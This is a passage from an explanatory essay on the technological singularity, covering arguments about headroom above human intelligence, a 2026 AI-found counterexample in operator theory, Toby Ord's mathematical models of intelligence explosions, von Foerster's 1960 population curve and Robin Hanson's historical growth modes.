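| Lossless copying | Starting, pausing and restoring copies with all their memories | Collective |
| Sharing of experience | Many copies learning from what one of them did | Collective |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For every copy of an AI that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs as well as individual ones.

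Memory is the best candidate on the list for turning a difference of degree into a difference of kind. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they understand complicated subjects by grouping details into concepts. A mind that could hold a million details at once might see a pattern that doesn't break up into concepts small enough for us. But more capacity could also have the opposite effect. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they take in and give out information slowly. A machine without that limit might never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give models some of our abstractions anyway, though Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

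### What the gap between chimpanzees and people shows

The main evidence for differences of kind is that there seems to have been at least one already. Yudkowsky used to illustrate this in lectures with a line representing intelligence, which he reproduced in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein are all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. He argued that the two people have the same brain parts with minor adjustments, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was Einstein.

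When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right. He and Yudkowsky may have been thinking of different scales. The village idiot and Einstein are close together in the design of their brains but very far apart in their contributions to physics. Yudkowsky has since conceded that AI took longer than he expected to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. He did not take back his claim about the room above Einstein, and this slow progress is not evidence against it.

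He expects that intelligence above Einstein's is possible because evolution shaped brains for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and people only recently began using them for physics. He also notes that a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head, although the brain has trillions of connections. Hutter likewise sees no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale, even for biological minds. Walsh also describes human intelligence as one point on a wide spectrum.

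Still, a large gap below us does not show that there is another above us. Hutter imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. A child who has learned to play perfectly is far better than a beginner, but nobody can play better than the child, and a faster computer would only find the same moves sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody can compute it, so players can keep improving for a very long time. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess. He doubts that people already achieve their goals nearly as well as possible, but says he "cannot rule it out".

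Watching the slow-motion recordings that Hutter imagined would be one way to test whether there are levels above human intelligence. If people were close to the upper limit of intelligence, they could understand a society of superhuman minds by watching it slowly enough. If slow motion didn't help, those minds would differ from ours in more than speed.

### Deutsch's argument that people are already universal

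The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks slow motion would always be enough. He set out his reasons in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast episode *David Deutsch*. In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. People can overcome those limits with technology. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
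3. So another mind could be permanently beyond us only if it had concepts that we could not grasp with any amount of extra hardware.
4. There are no such concepts.

Deutsch defended the fourth step, which is the important one, in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and the discussion thread *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* reproduces the passages. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered that if computers and paper could not make up for our limits, the world would not be explicable, and that believing in such a world is like believing in the supernatural. In his view people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can. He guessed that every true AI would also be a universal explainer, and therefore a person.

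The first step, which Yampolskiy also relied on, is true but doesn't establish what people can do in a lifetime. If a language model carries out 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations to write a page, a person doing them by hand, at one per second without sleep, would need about three million years. Deutsch accepts this. He says people would need longer than the age of the universe to solve many cases of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Machines have the same kind of limit. Hutter thinks there may be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Universality in principle therefore allows enormous differences in practice, and it can't show that people are near the highest possible level of intelligence.

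The second step shifts from people as they are today to people with upgraded brains. A commenter in the thread agreed that a person whose brain slowly gained better hardware might come to understand anything, but doubted that this future self could explain it to the present one, any more than an adult could explain to a kindergartner what group theory implies for semiconductors. So Deutsch may be right about people with unlimited upgrades, but they could be as far above today's people as any AI.

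Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. Another commenter mentioned the Ackermann function. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and its value for 5 and 5 has far more digits than the universe has atoms. With unlimited paper and time, the commenter could work out the second number but would not understand it. Someone else in the thread objected that Deutsch's claim is about explanation, not computation. That is a fair reading of the book, but it means the theory of computation can't support the fourth step.

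Deutsch's remaining argument is that concepts beyond our reach would make the world inexplicable. This doesn't seem to follow. Quantum theory was just as explicable before there were people, when no animal could understand it, so something could be explicable to some possible mind without being explicable to us. Deutsch replies that apes and people are on opposite sides of a threshold. He thinks a surgeon who could rewire an ape's neurons in enough detail could give it a fully human mind, so apes mainly lack the right program. He may be right, but this doesn't show that there are no further thresholds above ours.

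Deutsch's opponents cannot give an example of a thought that no person can have. Patel asked instead about differences between people. He said that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level on a literacy survey, which meant they could not find the expiry date on a driver's license, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that with so many people, the obstacle must be culture or interest, not hardware. He compared them with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel pointed out that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that an unmeasured factor, such as how parents respond to a child's appearance, might explain this.

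Deutsch is talking about what people could learn in the right circumstances, so Patel's evidence doesn't refute him. But the evidence is a problem for anyone who uses Deutsch's argument in a forecast, because forecasts are about what people will manage to understand in the time they have.

### Rosenbloom's doubt about headroom

Someone can reject universality and still think there is little room above human intelligence, as the computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom does in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023). He defines intelligence by an ideal, which at the simplest of his three levels is a mind that always chooses the best action given its goals, its memories and what it senses. Real minds only approximate this ideal, and a superhuman mind would approximate it better than a person does. An "intelligence singularity" requires machines to build a series of better machines,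 each improving on the last by at least as large a percentage as before. Rosenbloom doubts there is enough room between people and the ideal for more than "a small number of degrees" of improvement.

The number of steps depends on where people start. If they achieve 50% of the ideal and each generation is 10% better than the one before, the seventh generation reaches 97% and there can't be an eighth. If they achieve only 1%, there is room for 48 generations. Rosenbloom's doubt is a reminder that the ideal is a ceiling, but he doesn't estimate how close people are to it.

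Minds close to the ideal could also get very different results from one another. Suppose a project takes a thousand steps, each of which has to be right. Someone who gets 99% of steps right will finish it without an error about once in 23,000 tries. Someone who gets 99.99% right will succeed about 90% of the time, despite being less than one percentage point better on each step. Even if Rosenbloom is right about headroom, the last small improvements could matter more than the large ones before them.

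### The mathematics of 2026

AI's recent results in mathematics make it possible to test some of this. The best example is the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators, rules that move the points of a space. When you rotate a ball, for instance, the line through its poles stays in place. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear operator on a complex space with finitely many dimensions keeps at least one line in place. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions, also keeps some closed subspace in place, other than the zero point and the whole space.

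In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators that keep no such part in place, but only in Banach spaces, a broader class, so the question remained open for Hilbert spaces. In 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper arguing that the answer for Hilbert spaces is yes. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample by an internal version of Claude, which proves that the answer is no. The counterexample is five pages long, according to the title of Antipov (2026), *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research").

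People could follow the argument almost at once, and they had explained and checked it within four days. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of the construction. The auditors rebuilt the formal version, 3,753 lines in the proof language Lean, and three separate proof checkers accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and not the easier Banach case.

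An answer can be much harder to find than to check. It takes a while to find which two numbers multiply to 8,051, but only a moment to confirm that 83 × 97 works. Claude's counterexample was also harder to find than to check, so it is consistent with a difference of degree. It may still count as quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since people had failed at the task in practice, and at least two of them had been trying to prove the opposite. It is also a reason to doubt that intelligence beyond the human level would be of little use, however close people are to Rosenbloom's ideal.

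Other results from 2026 show the advantage of being able to produce a large amount of work. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with formal proofs. If a mathematician needed a month to study each one, 300 of them would take 25 years. People might be able to understand every paper in the batch and still not keep up with the AI.

One proof that people can follow doesn't show that they could follow every proof a machine might find. The proof is only five pages long, and mathematicians pay most attention to results they can understand. It also doesn't show whether the model had one deep insight or tried thousands of ideas until one worked. Few other subjects have anything like a proof checker. A chimpanzee can see that a key opens a door without understanding locks, and people could similarly see that a machine's plan for a company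 or an army works without understanding why.

A proof that passes every checker but that experts can't understand after years of work would be stronger evidence of a difference of kind. *Estamos cerca que la IA resuelva un problema* (Pastor, 2026) reports the view that AI is close to solving a problem whose solution people cannot explain. According to *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»* (Alonso, 2026), the mathematics writer Jordana Cepelewicz describes a milder version, in which AI already gives correct but opaque answers and experts then have the hard work of making them understandable.

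If experts eventually understand a proof, it was within human reach. But however long they fail, their failure cannot show that the proof is beyond people, because experts who have failed for twenty years might succeed in the twenty-first. A proof with a trillion steps would take someone about 32,000 years to read at one step per second, and no one can say whether a reader who lived that long would understand it at the end.

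### What follows for a highest level

If Deutsch is right, there is one highest level of intelligence, and people are already on it, along with any machine that can explain things, whereas the classic prediction puts the highest level above humans. People could still lose a contest with machines on their own level. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Spanish conquistadors defeated people whose brains were no different from their own.

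If there are only a few levels above human intelligence, the prediction of one singularity and one superintelligence would be closer to true, because machines could reach the top level. But the first machine to surpass people might reach only the next level, with more levels above it. Many machines could also reach the top, and Hutter says that machines at any upper limit would differ only in speed and in the information they had.

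The third possibility is that intelligence lies on a continuum. Genewein and colleagues take this view, with AIXI as a limit that no machine can reach. It fits the evidence best, because nearly all the known advantages of machines are differences of degree, and people can follow the results of 2026. On a continuum, a later system can surpass the most intelligent one so far. Even a small lead may decide a great deal. Hutter compares a society of minds near the limit to a sport in which the winner finishes a split second ahead of the rest and takes everything.

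## When growth reaches a mathematical singularity and when it does not

If intelligence has no highest level, it could keep rising forever, or it could rise past every level by a particular date. A mathematical singularity is a finite time at which a quantity in a model grows without bound. If AI's growth followed a model with a singularity, "the singularity" would have an exact meaning and a single date, which would support the claim that there will be one event. Other models describe equally dramatic growth, but their equations don't single out any date.

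In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out which feedback loops lead to a mathematical singularity. He finds that the outcome depends much more on how soon each AI follows the last than on how far it surpasses it.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Most models of self-improving AI use a single number, A, for the AI's capability. They then assume that the speed at which A rises depends on A itself:

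dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

The constant k sets the pace, and r describes how strongly a gain in capability speeds up further gains. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of growth, and growth is exponential, like savings at compound interest. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and growth eventually falls behind every exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. The table shows five cases that start at A = 1 and at first grow by 10% a year (k = 0.1).

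| r | Kind of growth | A after 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than a straight line | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| 0 | Straight line | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The last row reaches infinity at ten years. To see why, rewrite the equation for r = 2 as dA/A<sup>2</sup> = k dt and add up both sides from the start, when A has the value A<sub>0</sub>. This gives 1/A<sub>0</sub> − 1/A = kt, or

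A = A<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kA<sub>0</sub>t).

The denominator shrinks to zero at t = 1/(kA<sub>0</sub>), which is ten years here. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

Every r above 1 produces a mathematical singularity, but it may be far away. It arrives after a time of 1/((r − 1)kA<sub>0</sub><sup>r−1</sup>). With the same starting growth of 10% a year, that is 100 years if r = 1.1 and 1,000 years if r = 1.01. A forecaster who learns that r is slightly above 1 therefore learns little about this century.

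*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses the r = 2 case to calculate a date. Kendiukhov took processor performance as a crude measure of AI, assumed that it doubles every 18 months, and put human level at 100 times the present value. Human engineers would reach that level in about ten years. AI would then take over its own engineering, and A would become infinite 2.2 years later. Misjudging human level by a factor of ten moves the date by less than five years, but this robustness depends on r = 2. Kendiukhov offered the numbers only as an illustration, and also found a plausible growth rule that produces no date.

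The value of r has to come from somewhere, and several recent models take it from the economist Charles Jones. In his model of research,

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad stressed. If L stays fixed, growth is slower than exponential. But suppose AI does all the research and A is its efficiency, the amount of research labor that each unit of computing power can supply. Then L = CA, where C is computing power, and putting this into the equation gives r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. For instance, if twice as many researchers produce one and a half times as much, λ is about 0.58, and any β below that is enough.

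Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in efficiency, not intelligence. The number of researchers grows rapidly, but they are no cleverer than before. He regards the model as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but nobody has yet modeled that part properly.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With the formula kA<sup>r</sup>, any growth that is faster than exponential leads to a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Replace kA<sup>r</sup> with any positive function f(A). Since f(A) is the speed at which A rises, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

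t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A<sub>0</sub> to infinity.

If infinitely many doublings of A take a finite total time, A becomes infinite at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Exponential growth does not meet it because every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time.

Growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity. If f(A) = A log A, the speed more than doubles whenever A doubles, but A is still finite on every date because the doublings don't get shorter quickly enough. The tenth doubling takes roughly a tenth of one unit of time and the hundredth roughly a hundredth, so the total time grows like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite sum. Under this rule, the logarithm of A doubles in equal periods. If A starts at 10 and the period is a year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three,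 and it passes the number of atoms in the observable universe in the seventh year.

Growth like this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of others they could learn from. Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the technological singularity, preferred this kind of growth and did not expect a mathematical singularity. Ord recounts that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil argued that infinite knowledge could hardly come "from a finite world".

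In continuous models this middle ground is narrow. Squaring the logarithm, or raising it to any power above 1, makes A infinite in finite time again. We also can't infer much about how high A is for most of the time from the fact that it becomes infinite. If f(A) = e<sup>A</sup>, A becomes infinite on a definite date, but about nine hours earlier (with time measured in years) it has only reached about 7, while the hyperbola 1/(t* − t) has reached about 1,000.

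### Improvement in rounds

All these equations assume that even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the next one, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker 30 meters away, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room before it can be amplified again. These steps are so short that a person hears a smooth rise. In AI development, one trip around the loop might involve designing, training and testing a new model, so each step could last months or years.

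Ord therefore treats growth as a series of rounds, each of which adds f(A) to A. If f(A) = A<sup>2</sup> and A starts at 1, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous version, with k = 1, A would become infinite after one unit of time. If each round took that long, A would only have reached 2 by then. In the version with rounds, A can never become infinite for any function f, however steep, because by any date there have been a finite number of rounds and each one added a finite amount.

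The only way around this is for the rounds to get shorter. The generation time, T<sub>n</sub>, is the time that the nth round takes. Ord proves that A has a mathematical singularity exactly when two things are true:

- T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … has a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many ever-shorter stretches.
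- The gains in A add up to infinity, so that A eventually passes every level.

Both conditions are necessary because a finite number of rounds cannot take A to infinity, and infinitely many rounds cannot either if their combined gains stay below a fixed limit. Together they are sufficient because all the rounds finish by a certain date, and by then A has passed every finite level.

Suppose the first generation takes a year. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, … years, and the total is infinite. If it is n<sup>2</sup> times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9, … years, and all of them finish within about 20 months. Moravec noticed this difference in 1999.

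Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for narrowly missing the other. Ord gives two examples in which the growth without a singularity would be far more alarming to live through than the growth with one. In the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, … years, and each one multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after 25 months it has 620 digits, but there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. This growth reaches a singularity after about a hundred years, but one year before then A has gained only about 460.

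Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose that every generation takes a year and that successive generations multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half, and keeps falling toward zero. There can't be a singularity, because the generation time stays at one year, even though a chart of the doubling times would seem to be heading for one. Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite becomes the usual case once growth happens in rounds.

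### Solomonoff's example with a one-month floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop in which each generation takes less time than the last. He noted that the price of computing was halving about every four years, and assumed that the pace of this decline was proportional to the size of the computer science community. When there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the community has doubled, so the price halves every two years. The same money then buys more artificial scientists, who lower the price further.

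The date of the infinity depends on the budget. Solomonoff calculated that if each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human community, growth would become infinite in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth it would take 21.5, less than five times as long as with the full budget. Solomonoff did not believe growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years calculated for the tenth-size budget.

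Ord retells the idea with simpler numbers. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and by then computers are infinitely fast. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because people or machines still have to build each new computer and check that it works.

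| Doubling | Speed afterward | Month it is complete, no floor | Month it is complete, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3rd | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4th | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5th | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6th | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7th | 128 | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 8th | 256 | 47.81 | 49.5 |

The two histories are identical for almost four years. Then the floor takes effect, and computers double in speed once a month from the sixth doubling on. This growth is exponential, so there is no singularity. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, whereas without the floor they would be infinitely fast. After five years they are 262,144 times as fast, and each further year multiplies the speed by 4,096. With a floor of six months, the yearly factor would be only 4.

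With the floor, growth is exponential because each round doubles the speed. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would be linear. If each round multiplied the speed by more than the last, growth would be faster than exponential, but the speed still could not reach infinity in a finite time.

Each generation of AI improvement seems almost certain to take some minimum time. Ord notes that the loops that could improve AI take anywhere from decades, for a successor to today's best chip-making machines, to months, for a better way of training models, to seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software around it. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they soon run out of improvements unless the slower parts change too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation need not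 shorten the next, and that validating improvements may require more resources over time.

Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over their work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally it levels off.

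No date in this sequence stands out as "the" singularity. Historians could choose the month when growth began to speed up, the month when it reached full machine speed, or the month when it began to slow.

### What depends on the measure

The value of r depends on how capability is measured as well as on the AI. If a chess program's Elo rating rises by 40 points a year, the rating grows linearly, so r = 0. But because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold every decade, which is exponential growth with r = 1.

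Taking logarithms can also turn growth that is faster than exponential into ordinary exponential growth. When the quantity went from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, its base-10 logarithm went from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8.

Whether there is a mathematical singularity depends less on the choice of measure. If A passes every level by a certain date, so does the logarithm of A, although it is much smaller (when A reaches a trillion, its base-10 logarithm is only 12). The two measures therefore agree on whether there is a singularity and on its date. Generation time does not depend on the scale used for intelligence at all, so if generation times have a minimum above zero, no measure that is finite after every round can show a singularity.

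The answer can change when one of the two measures has a maximum. Suppose a machine fails at 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over ten months. But the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 after five months, 100 after nine, and infinity after ten. This curve is the hyperbola of the r = 2 case. The infinite value means only that the machine has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

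Ord makes this point with the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, and borrows a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates and that only the one at the center was real. The singularity in the machine's tenth month is likewise a "coordinate singularity".

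One of the most popular measures of AI progress works in a similar way. The evaluation group METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in hours of human work. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer work in the test. It could still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another AI might do far harder work with much less computing power. The time horizon also measures how long an AI can keep going rather than how fast it works, so Ord doubts that a rising horizon would quickly shorten generation times.

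Efficiency has a related weakness, because it could go to infinity while broader ability stayed finite. Much recent progress came from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce an AI that excels at problems whose answers nobody can check so cleanly. A singularity is impossible on the Legg-Hutter measure, however fast machines improve, because no agent can score higher than AIXI.

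### Where growth could stop

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects capability to become infinite. Genewein and colleagues write that frictions normally slow hyperbolic growth long before the singularity and bend the curve into an S, and that nobody knows when this will happen to automated AI research. The simplest S-shaped curve comes from adding a brake to the exponential equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA<sup>2</sup>/K

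While A is small compared with the ceiling K, the brake is negligible. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as it would be without one. At K the two terms cancel and growth stops. A similar brake can stop hyperbolic growth. Because the brake is so weak at first, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, and a growth model that omits it can be useful for years even though its final prediction is impossible.

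Ord lists several places where the ceiling might be:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, can't predict chaotic systems far ahead, and will lose a game that is stacked against it.
- Resources may run out. The sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching the others would be slow.
- Silicon chips, even perfect ones, may fall well short of what physics allows.
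- Neural networks may make poor use of the computing power they run on, even in their best possible form.
- Training data may lack what an AI needs for some skills, such as knowledge that people never put into words.
- The first self-improving AI may have flaws that stop the process before it reaches any of these limits.

An intelligence explosion stops at the lowest limit on its growth. Suppose a project's learning method can take it to at most 100 times its starting ability, while its chips would allow 1,000 times. It stops at 100. A second project has the same chips and starting ability but a better method, which would allow 5,000 times, so it stops at the chips' limit of 1,000. Both have had an intelligence explosion and both may have outclassed every human expert, but the second is ten times as capable as the first, and both are still far below the limit of intelligence itself.

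Superintelligences would all be alike in ability if every intelligence explosion ran to the first ceiling on the list, as people often assume when they picture the result as a perfectly rational mind. If an explosion stops earlier, its final level depends on the chips, data and methods the project had, so the fact that growth stopped is no evidence that there is one top level.

### The population that was due to become infinite

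In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering two thousand years. The curve reaches infinity on November 13, 2026, and Thorstad used it as a warning about growth that looks explosive. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow at a faster rate instead of running into shortages. The best fit had an r of 2.01. Under their formula, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. That gives 2.7 billion for 1960, close to the true figure of about 3 billion, and more than 200 billion for the start of 2026.

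The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social or natural limits to take effect. Like Solomonoff, von Foerster treated the infinity as a sign that something would have to change.

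The formula predicted world population well for a long time. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Kendiukhov, the hyperbolic trend had ended around 1970, but the totals stayed near the curve for some time afterward. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates the visible failure to the 1990s. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

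The time humans take to reproduce would have been enough to keep the population from becoming infinite. According to Shendruk, the formula implied a doubling time of 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Pregnancy lasts nine months and only some people can become pregnant, so the population could not have doubled in six months. The growth rate began to fall decades earlier, when couples started having fewer children.

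Population growth shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data and then fail within a few decades. AI may not follow the same course, because couples had reasons to want smaller families, while AI companies compete to release their next models sooner.

Measurements of AI have the same limitation. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. This pattern never reaches infinity, although capability would be about 310 times higher after a year and many people would conclude that a singularity was coming. Ord points out that no finite series of measurements can show whether growth will reach infinity without strong assumptions, because the sum of the generation times depends on rounds that haven't happened yet. A measured r above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, though weaker than the standard formula makes it look.

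### Danger without infinity

Self-improving AI could still bring rapid progress without a singularity. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and does nothing else. Progress that was exponential before stays exponential, with no acceleration after the initial jump and no singularity. But each year now brings what used to be ten years of progress. A government that needs two years to pass a law would be regulating systems twenty years more advanced than those it studied at the start.

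Ord warns that AI research could accelerate more than AI safety research, and more than society's ability to understand what is happening. If each new model is much more capable than the last, people will have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before they face very powerful ones. Being a few months behind the leading company would also mean a larger gap in capability. In the example with the one-month floor, computers become 4,096 times faster in a year, and no institution that now oversees AI could keep up.

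## One explosion or several

If growth never becomes infinite, no equation gives the date of the explosion, and people have to decide where one explosion ends and the next begins. Historians have the same problem with wars. The First World War helped to cause the Second, but we count two wars because about twenty years of peace separated them. A hydrogen bomb also works in two stages, a fission explosion that sets off a fusion explosion, but everybody calls it one explosion because there is no pause between them. The first event helps to cause the second in both examples, so the count depends on whether there is a pause between them.

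### A test for counting

During a pause in AI progress, growth might continue at a steady rate, perhaps a much higher one than before. A usable test is to count two explosions if the growth rate rises to several times its old level, holds roughly steady for at least three doublings, and then again rises to several times that level. If the rate keeps rising, or levels off only briefly, this counts as one explosion.

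The test measures the pause in doublings because three years is much longer relative to a doubling time of a month than to one of a century. The choice of three doublings is arbitrary, so a forecaster should fix the number in advance. The forecaster also has to say what is growing, since AI research could explode twice while the wider economy, which reacts more slowly, sped up only once.

A stricter test would also require each speed-up to be abrupt. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when world output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many, such as doubling in one year when it had never before doubled in four. The only cases it finds are between 10,000 and 3,000 BC. The Industrial Revolution, the most famous speed-up in history, doesn't qualify.

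Explosions that overlap have no pause between them, but it would be odd to call them one explosion if each would have happened without the other. In *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*, on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, Rick Searle imagined different countries reaching different singularities at about the same time, though he was deeply skeptical of the whole idea. China, for instance, might get there by genetically enhancing human intelligence, and another country by using AI. Searle also mentions a 2009 talk in which Michael Nielsen, an expert on quantum computing, suggested that there might be two singularities in quick succession, the first from digital computers and the second from quantum computers designed by digital AIs. The second depends on the first, so these would count as two only if growth settled down in between.

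### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known historical case for several explosions. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) models two million years of world output as a series of "modes". In each mode, output doubles at a fixed interval until a faster mode takes over. His preferred model has three economic modes, and he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

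| What was growing | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 | about 145 times |

World output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming, so both easily pass the three-doubling test.

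Hanson explained the switches by supposing that each new mode starts as a small sector inside the old economy. It grows at its own fast rate from the start, but total growth hardly changes until the sector is large. Farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming dominated. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

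Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would be similar to one of the last three. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by 145 or 250 gives 16 or 9 days, so the next economy would double every week or two. If this new mode of growth became noticeable in 2041 and met no limits, then by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The date is much less certain than the speed. If each mode lasts for about as many doublings as an earlier one did, the predicted date for the next mode is 1976, 1996 or 2072. Hanson expected growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the switch, so he was not predicting an endless series of speed-ups.

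He also checked what the model would have predicted from data up to 1900. It got industry's doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but predicted that industry would not become dominant until 2060. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Three speed-ups are a small sample, and Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. The number of modes also depends on the formula. When he added exponentials together, he needed four economic modes, and the Industrial Revolution split into two, one with output doubling every 58 years from 1730 and another with output doubling every 15 years from 1903. Hanson suspected that the formula needed the 58-year mode only to describe a gradual change. That mode accounts for 3.2 doublings of output, so it barely passes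 the three-doubling test for a separate period.

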